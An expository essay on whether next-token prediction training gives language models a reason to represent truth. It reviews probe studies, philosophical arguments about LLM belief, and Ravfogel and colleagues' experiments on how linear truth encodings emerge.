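# Whether next-token prediction training gives language models reason to represent truth

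## What it means for a language model to represent truth

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of human writing, much of it from the web, by having it predict each word from the words before it. Human writing contains errors, myths and lies as well as facts, and the model gets no extra credit for predicting the facts. It is therefore an open question whether this training gives a model any reason to keep an internal record of what is true, as opposed to what people tend to say. The question matters in practice because anyone who could read such a record could check the model's output against it. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2023) examined both this question and the methods then available for finding the record.

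### Predicting the next word

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the start of a text, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign 44% to "all" and 33% to "the". This task is called next-token prediction, and it makes up pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer at each point is the token the writer wrote. Later phases train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

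Pretraining scores a model's predictions with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 6.64 bits if it gave a probability of one hundredth. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it computes, in the direction that lowers the average loss.

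Next-token prediction training can give a lower loss to a model that reproduces writers' errors than to one that is almost certain of the correct answer. Suppose that many sentences in the training text begin "The capital of Australia is", that 80% of the writers finish with Canberra (correctly) and 20% with Sydney, and that nothing earlier in the text distinguishes the two groups. A model that predicts 80% Canberra and 20% Sydney has a loss of 0.32 bits on each Canberra sentence and 2.32 bits on each Sydney sentence, for an average of 0.72 bits. A model that predicts 99% Canberra and 1% Sydney has almost no loss on the Canberra sentences but 6.64 bits on each Sydney sentence, for an average of 1.34 bits. Even a model that splits its probability evenly does better than this, with a loss of exactly 1 bit.

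If a share q of writers gives one answer, the rest give another, and the model gives the first answer probability p, the average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a related argument for whole models. They consider all the texts to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability, and compare the model's total probability for those texts with their actual share of the training distribution. If the two differ, scaling the model's probabilities for those texts up or down would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with a small gap. They also list factual errors in the training text among the sources of a model's own errors.

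### What the loss leaves open

Two models can make the same 80/20 prediction with quite different internals. One might store little more than how often Canberra follows these words, which is four times in five. Another might store Canberra as the capital, store separately that one writer in five gets this wrong, and combine the two. Both have a loss of 0.72 bits on the Australia sentences, so the loss on those sentences gives no reason to prefer either design. Levinstein and Herrmann think the second design may still be useful, since tracking what is true can help in predicting what people write.

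We have to look inside a model to tell which kind it is. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer revises the lists, drawing on those for earlier tokens, and the model computes its prediction from the final list for the latest token. These numbers are called activations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, define an internal representation of truth as a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag along with other information to compute its output.

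The second half of that definition is easy to overlook. In their 2023 paper they had got at it through three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Harding was writing mainly about linguistic properties, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, but the conditions carry over to truth:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. Someone who had only the activations could tell, better than by guessing, whether the statement was true.
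- **Use.** The model uses that information to do its task. Harding proposes to test this by intervention: remove the information from the activations, leave everything else as it was, and check whether the output gets worse.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong. A false statement tagged as true would then lead the rest of the model to process it as if it were true.

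Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference between containing information and using it with an uncle who gives stock tips. His tips are always wrong, so a relative can forecast the market accurately by reversing them. The tips therefore contain information about the market, but the relative's forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, since he follows his own tips unreversed when he buys shares. In the same way, an outside observer might extract accurate verdicts from a model's activations even though the model's own computation doesn't use them.

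Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition, and philosophers disagree about the third, misrepresentation. She includes it because a representation should help to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps a nearly identical condition on information but leaves misrepresentation out. Herrmann and Levinstein came to regard it as redundant for truth, since anything that labels statements as true or false can mislabel them. Use is the hardest condition to test. If a researcher changes a model's internal representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" where it had predicted "are". But a belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia could affect the output in many ways, depending on the rest of the text.

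### The 2023 probe tests

Researchers usually examine a model's internals with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the model's activations. To test for truth, they run statements through the model, take the activations at the last word (where information from the whole sentence may have collected), and train the probe to output "true" or "false" from those activations alone. High accuracy on new statements is evidence that the activations contain information about truth, in Harding's sense, but not that the model uses that information.

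Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), had built such probes from 6,084 labelled statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth, so that a probe could not succeed by learning facts about one topic. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, and added a seventh set of statements about capitals. The probes again did well, so Levinstein and Herrmann then tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

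| Statements tested | Negated statements in the probe's training | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | none | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | none | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts | about companies | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | none | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | none | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies | about scientific facts | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

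About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. The probes scored below that on negated facts. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored even lower, around 18%, because it would be wrong wherever it had been right on the original statements. These probes responded to the negation, but not as a probe that detected truth should. The third row is stronger evidence against them. Training there included the positive scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies, yet accuracy on negated facts only reached 53 to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably picked up some other feature that matches truth in the training sentences but diverges from it elsewhere.

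These results are dated because they come from one 2023 model, and later probes, such as the one in *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), handle negation. The tests are still useful because they showed how well a probe could score without having found a representation of truth.

Their second target was a method that needs no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that truth has a logical structure which few other features of a sentence are likely to share: a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be. Their contrast-consistent search takes pairs of opposed statements and trains a probe to give each member a number between 0 and 1, p⁺ for the first and p⁻ for the second. The training penalises two things:

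- inconsistency, (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², which is zero when the two numbers add up to 1;
- lack of confidence, the square of the smaller number, without which a probe could answer 0.5 to everything and pay nothing.

No part of this depends on which statement is actually true. (Nor do the probe's numbers measure how sure the model is. Answers of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a confidence penalty of 0.16, and answers of 0.99 and 0.01 almost none, so training pushes the probe towards the extremes whatever the state of the model.)

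In the original experiments the method worked fairly well, averaging 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the experimenters put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy stayed above 80%. UnifiedQA's activations seemed to carry the right answer even when its output did not. But the method was only about 62% accurate on GPT-J, the only one of the models built, like LLaMA, to predict text strictly from left to right.

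Levinstein and Herrmann tested the method on LLaMA 30b, using simple sentences and their negations as the pairs, and got between 50% and 57% accuracy. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true" and the experimenter counts the better of the two readings. Yet the probes met their training objective almost perfectly. In the last layer, they gave sentences without a negation 0.97 on average and sentences with one 0.04, so they had learned to detect the word "not". Burns and colleagues had foreseen this shortcut and tried to hide the negation by subtracting the average activation for each class of sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann made the same adjustment, but it did not hide the negation well enough, and they grant that a better adjustment probably exists. Their sentence pairs were also much simpler than the film reviews and other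 material in the original tests, so the result is weaker evidence against the earlier figures than against the idea that consistency by itself leads to truth.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Better data can deal with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's larger worry is about what would remain. To train a probe with labels, one needs statements whose truth nobody seriously disputes, which excludes "France is hexagonal", "We are morally responsible for our choices" and most claims about the effects of a minimum wage. Among the statements left over, a great many properties line up with truth. A probe might have found any of these:

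- true and commonly believed;
- true and easy to verify online;
- true and in the style of Wikipedia;
- true or asserted in textbooks;
- true or believed by most Westerners;
- accepted by the scientific community.

Each of these properties would score about as well as truth. If some labels are wrong, "commonly believed" might even score better. For example, the original set included the claim that humans have five senses, which many people would accept but which is not clearly true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) addresses a more recent version of the problem. When a model answers truthfully, a probe fitted to its activations cannot distinguish the correct answer from the answer the model is about to give.

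Some items on the list are easier to remove than others. Experimenters can separate truth from common belief by using popular misconceptions, whose labels are not in doubt. Sydney, for example, is not the capital of Australia, however many people write that it is. "Accepted by the scientific community" is much harder to remove, because experimenters mostly take their labels from scientists and textbooks.

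Dropping the labels does not help either, and here Levinstein and Herrmann offer a short proof. Take any statement x and any property P, such as being commonly believed. The exact opposite of "x is true and commonly believed" is "x is false or not commonly believed", and the probabilities of a claim and its opposite always add up to 1:

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1

A probe that outputs the first number for a statement and the second for its negation is perfectly consistent but has not isolated truth.

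The proof requires the probe to apply a different rule to negated sentences than to plain ones. If the probe tested whether each sentence was true and commonly believed, a true but little-known statement and its negation would both get 0, and the consistency penalty would raise the loss. But the LLaMA probes easily told negated sentences from plain ones, so a probe could readily switch rules. A probe for "believed by most people", which the paper also mentions, would not need to switch, because when most people accept a statement, they normally reject its negation. If most people thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, this probe would answer yes to "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and no to "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", and its loss would be close to zero.

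## Whether predicting words can require tracking truth

Language models might have a representation of truth that the failed probes of 2023 missed. Some critics argue on more general grounds that they have none, because a system that only learns to predict words cannot tell true from false. Levinstein and Herrmann considered two versions of this argument.

### The sceptics' case

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that a language model has no access to the meanings because its training data contain only forms. Its output makes sense to us, in their view, because readers supply the meaning. When people read a text, even one by a stranger, they build up a partial picture of the writer, including the writer's beliefs and intentions, and they do the same with a model's output.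 The model only stitches together forms from its training data according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They say it has no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) distinguishes the bare model, which only predicts the next token, from the chatbots that developers build around it. Given "The country to the south of Rwanda is", a bare model will probably predict "Burundi". But knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow those words is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He compares the first kind of knowledge to knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", which involves no fact about the world. To a human reader, Neil Armstrong's walk on the Moon is a fact, Frodo's return to the Shire is a fact within a story, and the little star is just a line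 in a rhyme, but the bare model predicts the next token in the same way for all three.

He also anticipates the reply that training might discover mechanisms that deserve names like "knowledge" or "belief", if those were the best way to predict text. He answers that whatever the mechanisms are, they "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the words the model predicts, because the model has no outside reality to check those words against. He accepts that a model stores knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

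Shanahan has since clarified his view without reversing it. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, had quoted him as a leading example of the view that LLMs are just next-token predictors, which they thought undersold systems that tell jokes and give advice. In reply, Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, regretted his wording and said he had been asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, not making a claim about what models ultimately are. He still finds the word misleading for a bare model, which is entirely passive. He thinks it applies most naturally to creatures that can check whether a pot is full of water and then change what they say, and that it needs fewer caveats as developers give models cameras, web access or a robot body.

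He does not return to his earlier claim that a model's mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. That claim matters more here than the vocabulary, because a model could represent truth whether or not we call that representation a belief.

### Means and ends

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a model outputs probabilities for the next token and that pretraining scores only those probabilities. But they deny that this settles how the model computes them. Tracking the truth could be a good way to predict words even though truth is not part of the training objective. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about her returns, and argue that it would be absurd to say she has no beliefs about firms because she is maximising profit.

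In decision theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is. Suppose a share will gain $100 if a firm wins a contract and lose $50 if it doesn't. For an investor who thinks the firm will win with probability p, the expected gain from buying is 100p − 50(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above one third. She wants only the money, but she needs to estimate how likely the firm is to win to decide whether to buy, and over many such decisions she will earn more if her estimates are accurate.

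A similar argument from evolution doesn't depend on deliberate choices. Levinstein and Herrmann cite the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau for the idea that true beliefs help creatures act successfully, and W. V. Quine for the remark that creatures whose inductions are always wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein point out that natural selection favours the spread of genes but still produced humans who track the truth, at least in some domains some of the time.

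Evolution is a closer parallel to training than decision theory is. Internal mechanisms that lower the loss tend to survive training, much as useful traits survive natural selection. Decision theory offers less support for an internal record specifically, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein themselves note, its central theorems derive an agent's beliefs from her preferences and require nothing specific inside her head.

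The reply also leaves part of the sceptics' case unanswered. In the published version of their paper, Levinstein and Herrmann treat worries about communicative intent, and about whether a model's words refer to anything, as separate questions, and cite other philosophers and computer scientists who have answered them. They do address Shanahan's further requirement that anything with beliefs must be able to update them in light of evidence. They reject the requirement and think a model could meet it anyway, because training changes the model's parameters and, even after training, new information in a prompt changes its later predictions.

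### When true beliefs do not pay

Levinstein and Herrmann describe two kinds of situation in which true beliefs are of little or no use. In the first, a creature loses nothing by having beliefs but gains little from having true ones. Stephen Stich argued in general terms that this is possible, and Rory Smead found situations in which evolution favours misperceiving the payoffs of an encounter with others. In the second, a creature does no better, or even does worse, if it forms beliefs at all. Peter Godfrey-Smith, Elliott Sober, Christopher Stephens and Smead modelled when an agent should learn from its environment and act on what it has learned, and when it should not.

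In a simple example of this kind, an animal chooses each day between two responses. The first response is right on 90% of days, and a smell in the air indicates the right response with 80% reliability, so always making the first response works better than following the smell. Combining the two sources of information doesn't help either. The smell indicates the second response on 26% of days (8% when it is correct and 18% when it is misleading), and on those days the second response has only a 31% chance of being right. The animal should therefore make the first response whatever it smells, and if forming an opinion about the day takes any energy, selection will work against doing so. But if the first response were right on only 60% of days, following the smell would work much better.

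These numbers lead to a different result for a language model, because it outputs probabilities and doesn't have to commit to one response. Suppose that one of two words comes next, the first of them 90% of the time, and that some clue in the text is as reliable as the smell. Without the clue, the lowest average loss a model can reach is 0.47 bits. With it, the model can give the rarer word a probability of 31% when the clue favors that word and 3% when it doesn't, which lowers the average loss to 0.36 bits. So a predictor can benefit from a clue that the animal should ignore. Using the clue could still have a drawback, since a model has a limited number of parameters and those that handle one clue are less available for others.

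The clue also has to improve on the predictions the model can already make. On the Australia sentences, for example, a model that already predicts the 80/20 split gains nothing from a record that Canberra is correct. How useful a representation of truth is therefore depends on the text, what else the model can use, and how much of the model's capacity the representation takes up. Philosophical argument can't determine these, which is why Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter.

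### Truth or the writer's opinion

The means-to-an-end argument defeats the claim that a next-token predictor cannot track truth, but it doesn't show how likely one is to do so. Levinstein and Herrmann ask only that we treat truth-tracking as a very live hypothesis.

The model also differs from the investor, whose returns depend on how the firms perform and who therefore needs accurate beliefs about them. The model's loss depends on what the writer put next, so strictly speaking it needs accurate information about writers. Facts about Canberra help only to the extent that they influence what people write about it. A record of what astrologers say about Mars is more useful for predicting an astrology column than a record of what Mars does. The argument does not show that truth would serve prediction better than a record of what a given author would say.

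Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that further research should identify the latent variables a model uses, which are things the text doesn't state but a predictor can infer from it and use to predict what follows. In their example, someone predicting coin tosses infers the coin's bias from past tosses and uses it to predict the next one. For text, candidates for such variables include the truth of a statement and the writer's opinion.

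A model might well keep records of both what is true and what people think. The two would be hard to tell apart on most questions, because people often write what is true, but they should differ on questions that a model could answer and people could not. On those, a record of human opinion would give roughly even odds, while a record of truth would give a confident answer. If a prompt listed many such questions, each followed by the correct answer, a good enough predictor should continue with correct answers, which would require more than a record of what people think. But human writing contains few such lists, so pretraining gives a model little practice at continuing them. A model could also have the relevant knowledge without applying it to the sentence it is processing, if checking the sentence didn't help predict the next word.

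Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, raise a different difficulty. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, and deny that this makes them beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false. Imagining is different: there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. In a purely pretrained model, an internal state is defective only if it leads to the wrong probabilities. If an inaccurate but simpler picture of the world turned out to be the best way to learn the training text, a model with that picture would be doing exactly what it was supposed to do. So even an accurate picture would not consist of beliefs, because its accuracy would be incidental to its job. They think that later training can change this if human raters reward truthful answers. (Shanahan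 had said that his own point holds for models with such training too.)

The conclusion about belief seems too strong, since natural selection did not aim at truth either, yet humans have beliefs. But the remark about inaccurate pictures is right whether or not we call the states involved beliefs. Pretraining favours an accurate picture of the world only where accuracy improves predictions.

### Four standards for belief

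In their follow-up paper, Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. No single standard is enough, as the 2023 probes had shown for accuracy and coherence.

Accuracy means that the verdicts researchers read from the model's internal state should mostly be right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Beliefs can be false, but there is a practical reason to require accuracy. To interpret a speaker of an unknown language, we would start by assuming that she is right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and leave harder subjects until later. The main reason, though, is that Herrmann and Levinstein want to attribute beliefs to models in order to explain why they perform so well, and true beliefs would help explain that. If a model's supposed beliefs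 were often wrong and this made no difference to its performance, something else would have to explain its success. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since misleading training data could leave a model with beliefs that were reasonable but false, but decided against it because reasonableness is harder to test and explains less.

That reasoning assumes that truth contributes to the success in question. For a pretrained model, success means a low loss, and the model can achieve that on the Australia sentences without representing the real capital. The accuracy standard makes sense if truth helps with prediction, so the standard can't also be a reason to think that truth helps.

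Coherence requires the verdicts to fit together. A model that treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should treat "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, and the method that reads its verdict on two separate statements should also work when "and" joins them. Uniformity requires the same method to work across subjects, from cities to the relative size of numbers. This standard mostly benefits researchers. A model could in principle track truth in a different way for each subject, but then researchers couldn't use what they had learned about cities to read its verdict on a question whose answer they didn't already know. Herrmann and Levinstein saw some weak evidence that models fall short of this standard in Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's finding that true and false statements about cities could separate along different directions in a model's activations depending on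 whether the statements contained a negation.

Use, which is close to Harding's condition of the same name, requires the model to rely on the state. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a prompt asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the state as a belief. Most cases are less clear, since true beliefs would help a model trying to deceive someone as much as one trying to inform them.

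Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that a state could meet these standards and still not be a belief. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept that her client is innocent. Like belief, acceptance guides what people do, has to be fairly consistent and occurs in every domain. Philosophers distinguish the two by what changes them. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. Current probes are too coarse to show that difference, so Friedman and Duede want researchers to combine them with tests of a model's behaviour across many contexts. The objection is serious for a system that predicts text, because to continue a fantasy novel well, a model has to treat dragons as real for as long as the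 novel lasts, and a probe might not distinguish the state that does this from belief.

### Two proposed experiments

Levinstein and Herrmann end their original paper with two ideas for better tests. One is based on the point that some contexts put more pressure on a system to get things right. Researchers could prompt the model to think hard about the sentence "Rome is the name of a country", instead of giving it the sentence alone, and then probe its activations. If the prompt makes the model's truth representation more prominent, a probe might find it more easily. Levinstein and Herrmann admit that their conceptual objections to probes would still apply. The prompt also makes a careful, correct answer the most likely continuation, so it would make a representation of what a careful writer would say more prominent too.

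The other idea is to probe models on statements about chance instead of known facts. For example, a prompt describes someone drawing a ball at random from an urn of six yellow balls and four purple ones. Researchers then probe the model on the statement "The ball drawn is purple", for which the right answer is 0.4. They can generate any number of these set-ups and label them without dispute. They can also see what a model's activations look like when it ought to be uncertain, which they can't do with well-known facts.

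The urns would also remove several properties that coincide with truth in ordinary test sentences. Nobody has an opinion about an urn a researcher has just made up, and no textbook or website mentions it. But the answer follows from the prompt by simple arithmetic, so a good result would not show that a model stores facts about the world. It also would not separate truth from the writer's opinion, because any competent writer would say 0.4 too. To separate them, the prompt would need someone who is wrong about the urn, such as a narrator who has miscounted the balls.

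## How ordinary text could reward a model for recording truth

Recording the truth didn't help a model predict the Australia sentences because nothing earlier in the text indicated whether the writer would put Canberra or Sydney. Real texts often contain such clues. Someone who has just written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon may be more likely to get Australia's capital wrong too, and a model that recognised the first error could adjust its prediction of the next answer. Two groups of researchers have developed versions of this idea and trained small models to test it.

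### Truthful and untruthful writers

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models learn to recognise kinds of writer. No source is right about everything, but the BBC and the New York Times share many beliefs and a similar style, so a model can treat them as members of one group, which they call a truthful persona. Given a new text, the model infers which group the writer belongs to and uses that to predict what comes next. In Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, a probe of the model's activations on the question alone could predict somewhat better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. Further training on truthful answers also raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%.

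To find out what in the training text might produce this, the researchers trained small models from scratch on arithmetic with invented operators. Each operator had two readings. For example, applying an operator to 3 and 2 could give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). They chose one reading at random to count as true and put an author's name before each equation. In one version of the data, two authors used the true reading at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each author was truthful about a different set of operators.

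When the authors in the training data formed groups, probes better predicted whether the model's next answer would be true, even on operators the probes had not been trained on. In a related test, the models were given a new author's true answers for three operators and had to predict that author's answers for a fourth. Models trained on data with groups predicted true answers, while those trained without groups predicted false ones because the training author most similar to the new one was wrong about the fourth operator.

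Other probes could read both answers from the same activations. They recovered the true answer in 92 to 100% of cases and the false one in 79 to 96%, whichever kind of author the equation named. Probes for an unrelated operation succeeded in at most 48% of cases. Joshi and colleagues concluded that the model computes both answers and then selects the one that fits the author.

But the reading that counted as true was chosen at random, and both groups were consistent, so nothing in the equations showed which group was truthful. The model only had to identify which group an author belonged to. Joshi and colleagues accept that superficial features could identify a truthful persona. A model might sort real writers by how formal their prose is, without checking their claims.

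### The gain from spotting a false statement

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed the names and the style. They start from the hypothesis that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false statements near other false ones, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. If a text claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that recognises this as false can assign a higher probability to the text later calling the Earth flat.

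Their artificial data contain only this pattern. Each example has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "the capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random picks from the full list of attributes. The choice of subjects is unrelated to which case holds, so a model can distinguish the cases only by comparing the first attribute with the correct one.

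The gain from doing so is easy to work out for a model that has memorised all the facts and now has to predict the second attribute. Let A be the number of attributes. If the model ignores the first pair, the best it can do is to give the correct attribute the probability a = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A, since a random pick is occasionally correct, and each of the others the probability b = (1 − ρ)/A. Its average loss is then

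−a log a − (A − 1) b log b

If it knows which case holds, its loss is zero when the attributes are correct and log A when they are random, for an average of (1 − ρ) log A. As A grows, the difference between the two losses approaches

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

which is the binary entropy of ρ. It measures how uncertain one is about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability ρ.

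With 512 attributes and ρ = 0.5, distinguishing true examples from false ones lowers the loss on the second attribute from 5.49 to 4.50 bits, a gain of 0.99 bits. With ρ = 0.99, the loss falls from 0.17 to 0.09 bits, a gain of 0.08. About four fifths of this gain comes from the one example in a hundred that is false. When a wrong attribute appears in such an example, a model that put nearly all its probability on the correct attribute has a loss of 15.6 bits, while a model that spread its probability evenly has a loss of 9. The first pair almost always reveals whether an example is true, because a random attribute is correct only once in 512 times.

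At ρ = 1 the gain is zero, because a model would get no benefit from being able to spot falsehoods if the training text contained none.

### How a small model makes the comparison

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a very simple transformer, the design behind most current language models. It had one layer, and it combined the tokens it had read by averaging their contributions. After training, the contributions followed a pattern that a false example, "France, Rome", illustrates. When the model reads "France", it adds a component for Paris, the attribute it recalls, and subtracts one for France. When it reads "Rome", it adds a component for Italy, the subject that Rome belongs to, and subtracts one for Rome. Together these give

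Paris − France + Italy − Rome

and nothing cancels. For "France, Paris" the sum is Paris − France + France − Paris, which is zero if the model gives all four components equal weight. With unequal weights some of it remains, but the vector is still shorter than for a false pair. Its squared length is smaller by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, where the αs are the weights on the two subject components and the βs those on the two attribute components.

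The difference in length affects the next prediction because a transformer rescales its activations to a standard length, a step called normalisation. When the model is about to predict Churchill's nationality, its activations contain the answer it recalls, "British", plus anything left over from the first pair. Suppose, to simplify, that the "British" component has length 1. Four leftover components of length 1, all at right angles, have a combined length of 2, so the total length is √5, and rescaling it to 1 shrinks the "British" component to about 0.45. If the first pair was true and cancelled completely, the "British" component keeps its length of 1. Larger components produce more confident predictions, so a true first statement makes the model more confident of the next fact it recalls. After a false one, the leftover "Paris" is also a candidate answer, and in the simple model it ties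 with "British".

Normalisation also produces a truth direction, a single direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. The activations always include a fixed component that marks the token's position. After rescaling, that component is larger when the first pair has cancelled and smaller when it hasn't, so a probe can tell true from false by its size. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation, no probe based on a weighted sum of the activations could separate the two at the first attribute in this model. In Harding's terms, the activations carry the information and the model uses it, since the difference in length that the probe detects also changes the model's confidence.

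### Facts first, truth later

The researchers then trained all the parameters of a one-layer model, including those that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. Within 1,000 batches the model had memorised the facts, and it gave the correct second attribute a probability of nearly 1 even when the first pair was false. A probe could not separate true from false until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, when the change came abruptly. At about the same time, the model became less confident after a false first pair.

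The order makes sense because a model must memorise the facts before it can compare an attribute with the one it recalls. The delay was probably long because the remaining gain was small. The truth direction took longer to appear when the share of true examples was higher, but it still appeared at ρ = 0.999.

Model size also mattered. Ravfogel and colleagues scored the probes by AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. They probed the model at the second subject, where it has to predict the second attribute. With 512 facts to learn, probes there reached 0.91 in the standard model, which used 256 numbers per token, but only 0.51 in one that used 32. At the first attribute, where knowing the truth would not yet help, probes reached only 0.57 in the standard model.

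When all the text was true, the fully trained model developed no truth direction. It learned to ignore the first pair and use only the current subject, so it had nothing to compare. The simpler model, which had to average over all the tokens, did develop a truth direction from true text alone. It had never seen a falsehood, so the ability to spot one can't have lowered its loss. A truth direction can therefore be a by-product of how a model stores facts, and finding one doesn't show that training rewarded the model for telling true from false.

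### Checks on language models

The researchers then used real sentences. They took simple facts from the CounterFact dataset, such as where people were born and which languages they speak, and made false versions by swapping in another answer of the same type. They joined the sentences in pairs, both true or both false, and trained small transformers of two to nine layers on one type of fact at a time. Training went through the same two phases as before. By the end, true and false sentences were almost perfectly separable in the final layer, and the models gave the memorised answer less probability after a false sentence. But the researchers had built the co-occurrence into the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary text contains it.

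The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, a Meta model that had learned from ordinary text. They gave it sentences about which languages people speak and measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer in the last sentence. After two false sentences, this probability was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. In the middle and later layers, a probe could separate true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy. The researchers calculated the average activations for true and for false sentences and added three times the difference to the model's activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

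That intervention provides evidence of use, which the 2023 probe tests lacked, but it doesn't settle what the model was using. In these sentences the true answer is usually also the more predictable one, so the difference between the averages could reflect how surprising a sentence was rather than whether it was true. A model that had learned to continue any pattern in its prompt would also expect another wrong answer after two wrong ones, which could explain the drop in confidence.

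Ravfogel and colleagues tested public checkpoints of EleutherAI's Pythia-6.9B, copies of the model saved at different points in its training, on CounterFact statements that followed either true or false ones. They measured how often the model completed a fact correctly, how much more uncertain its predictions were after false statements than after true ones (the entropy gap), and how accurately a probe classified the preceding statements as true or false.

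| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.479 | 0.818 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

An untrained model should score about 0.5, so the starting score of 0.383 suggests that these scores are noisy. The overall rise is still much too large to be noise. The two phases are less distinct than in the small models. Truth becomes easier to read while the model is still learning facts, perhaps because, as Ravfogel and colleagues suggest, a real model keeps encountering new facts. They also found no evidence that normalisation produces the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. The cancelling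 mechanism is therefore one way a model could record truth, but Pythia seems to do it differently.

### True, or merely usual

In the artificial data, the "true" attribute is the most frequent one. Even at ρ = 0.5, the correct attribute follows its subject about half the time, while each wrong one follows it about once in a thousand times. The model memorises the usual answer and compares new statements with it. If most of the training text gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same mechanism would treat "Canberra" as the error. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the truth that earlier probes found in language models as consistency with the majority of training examples.

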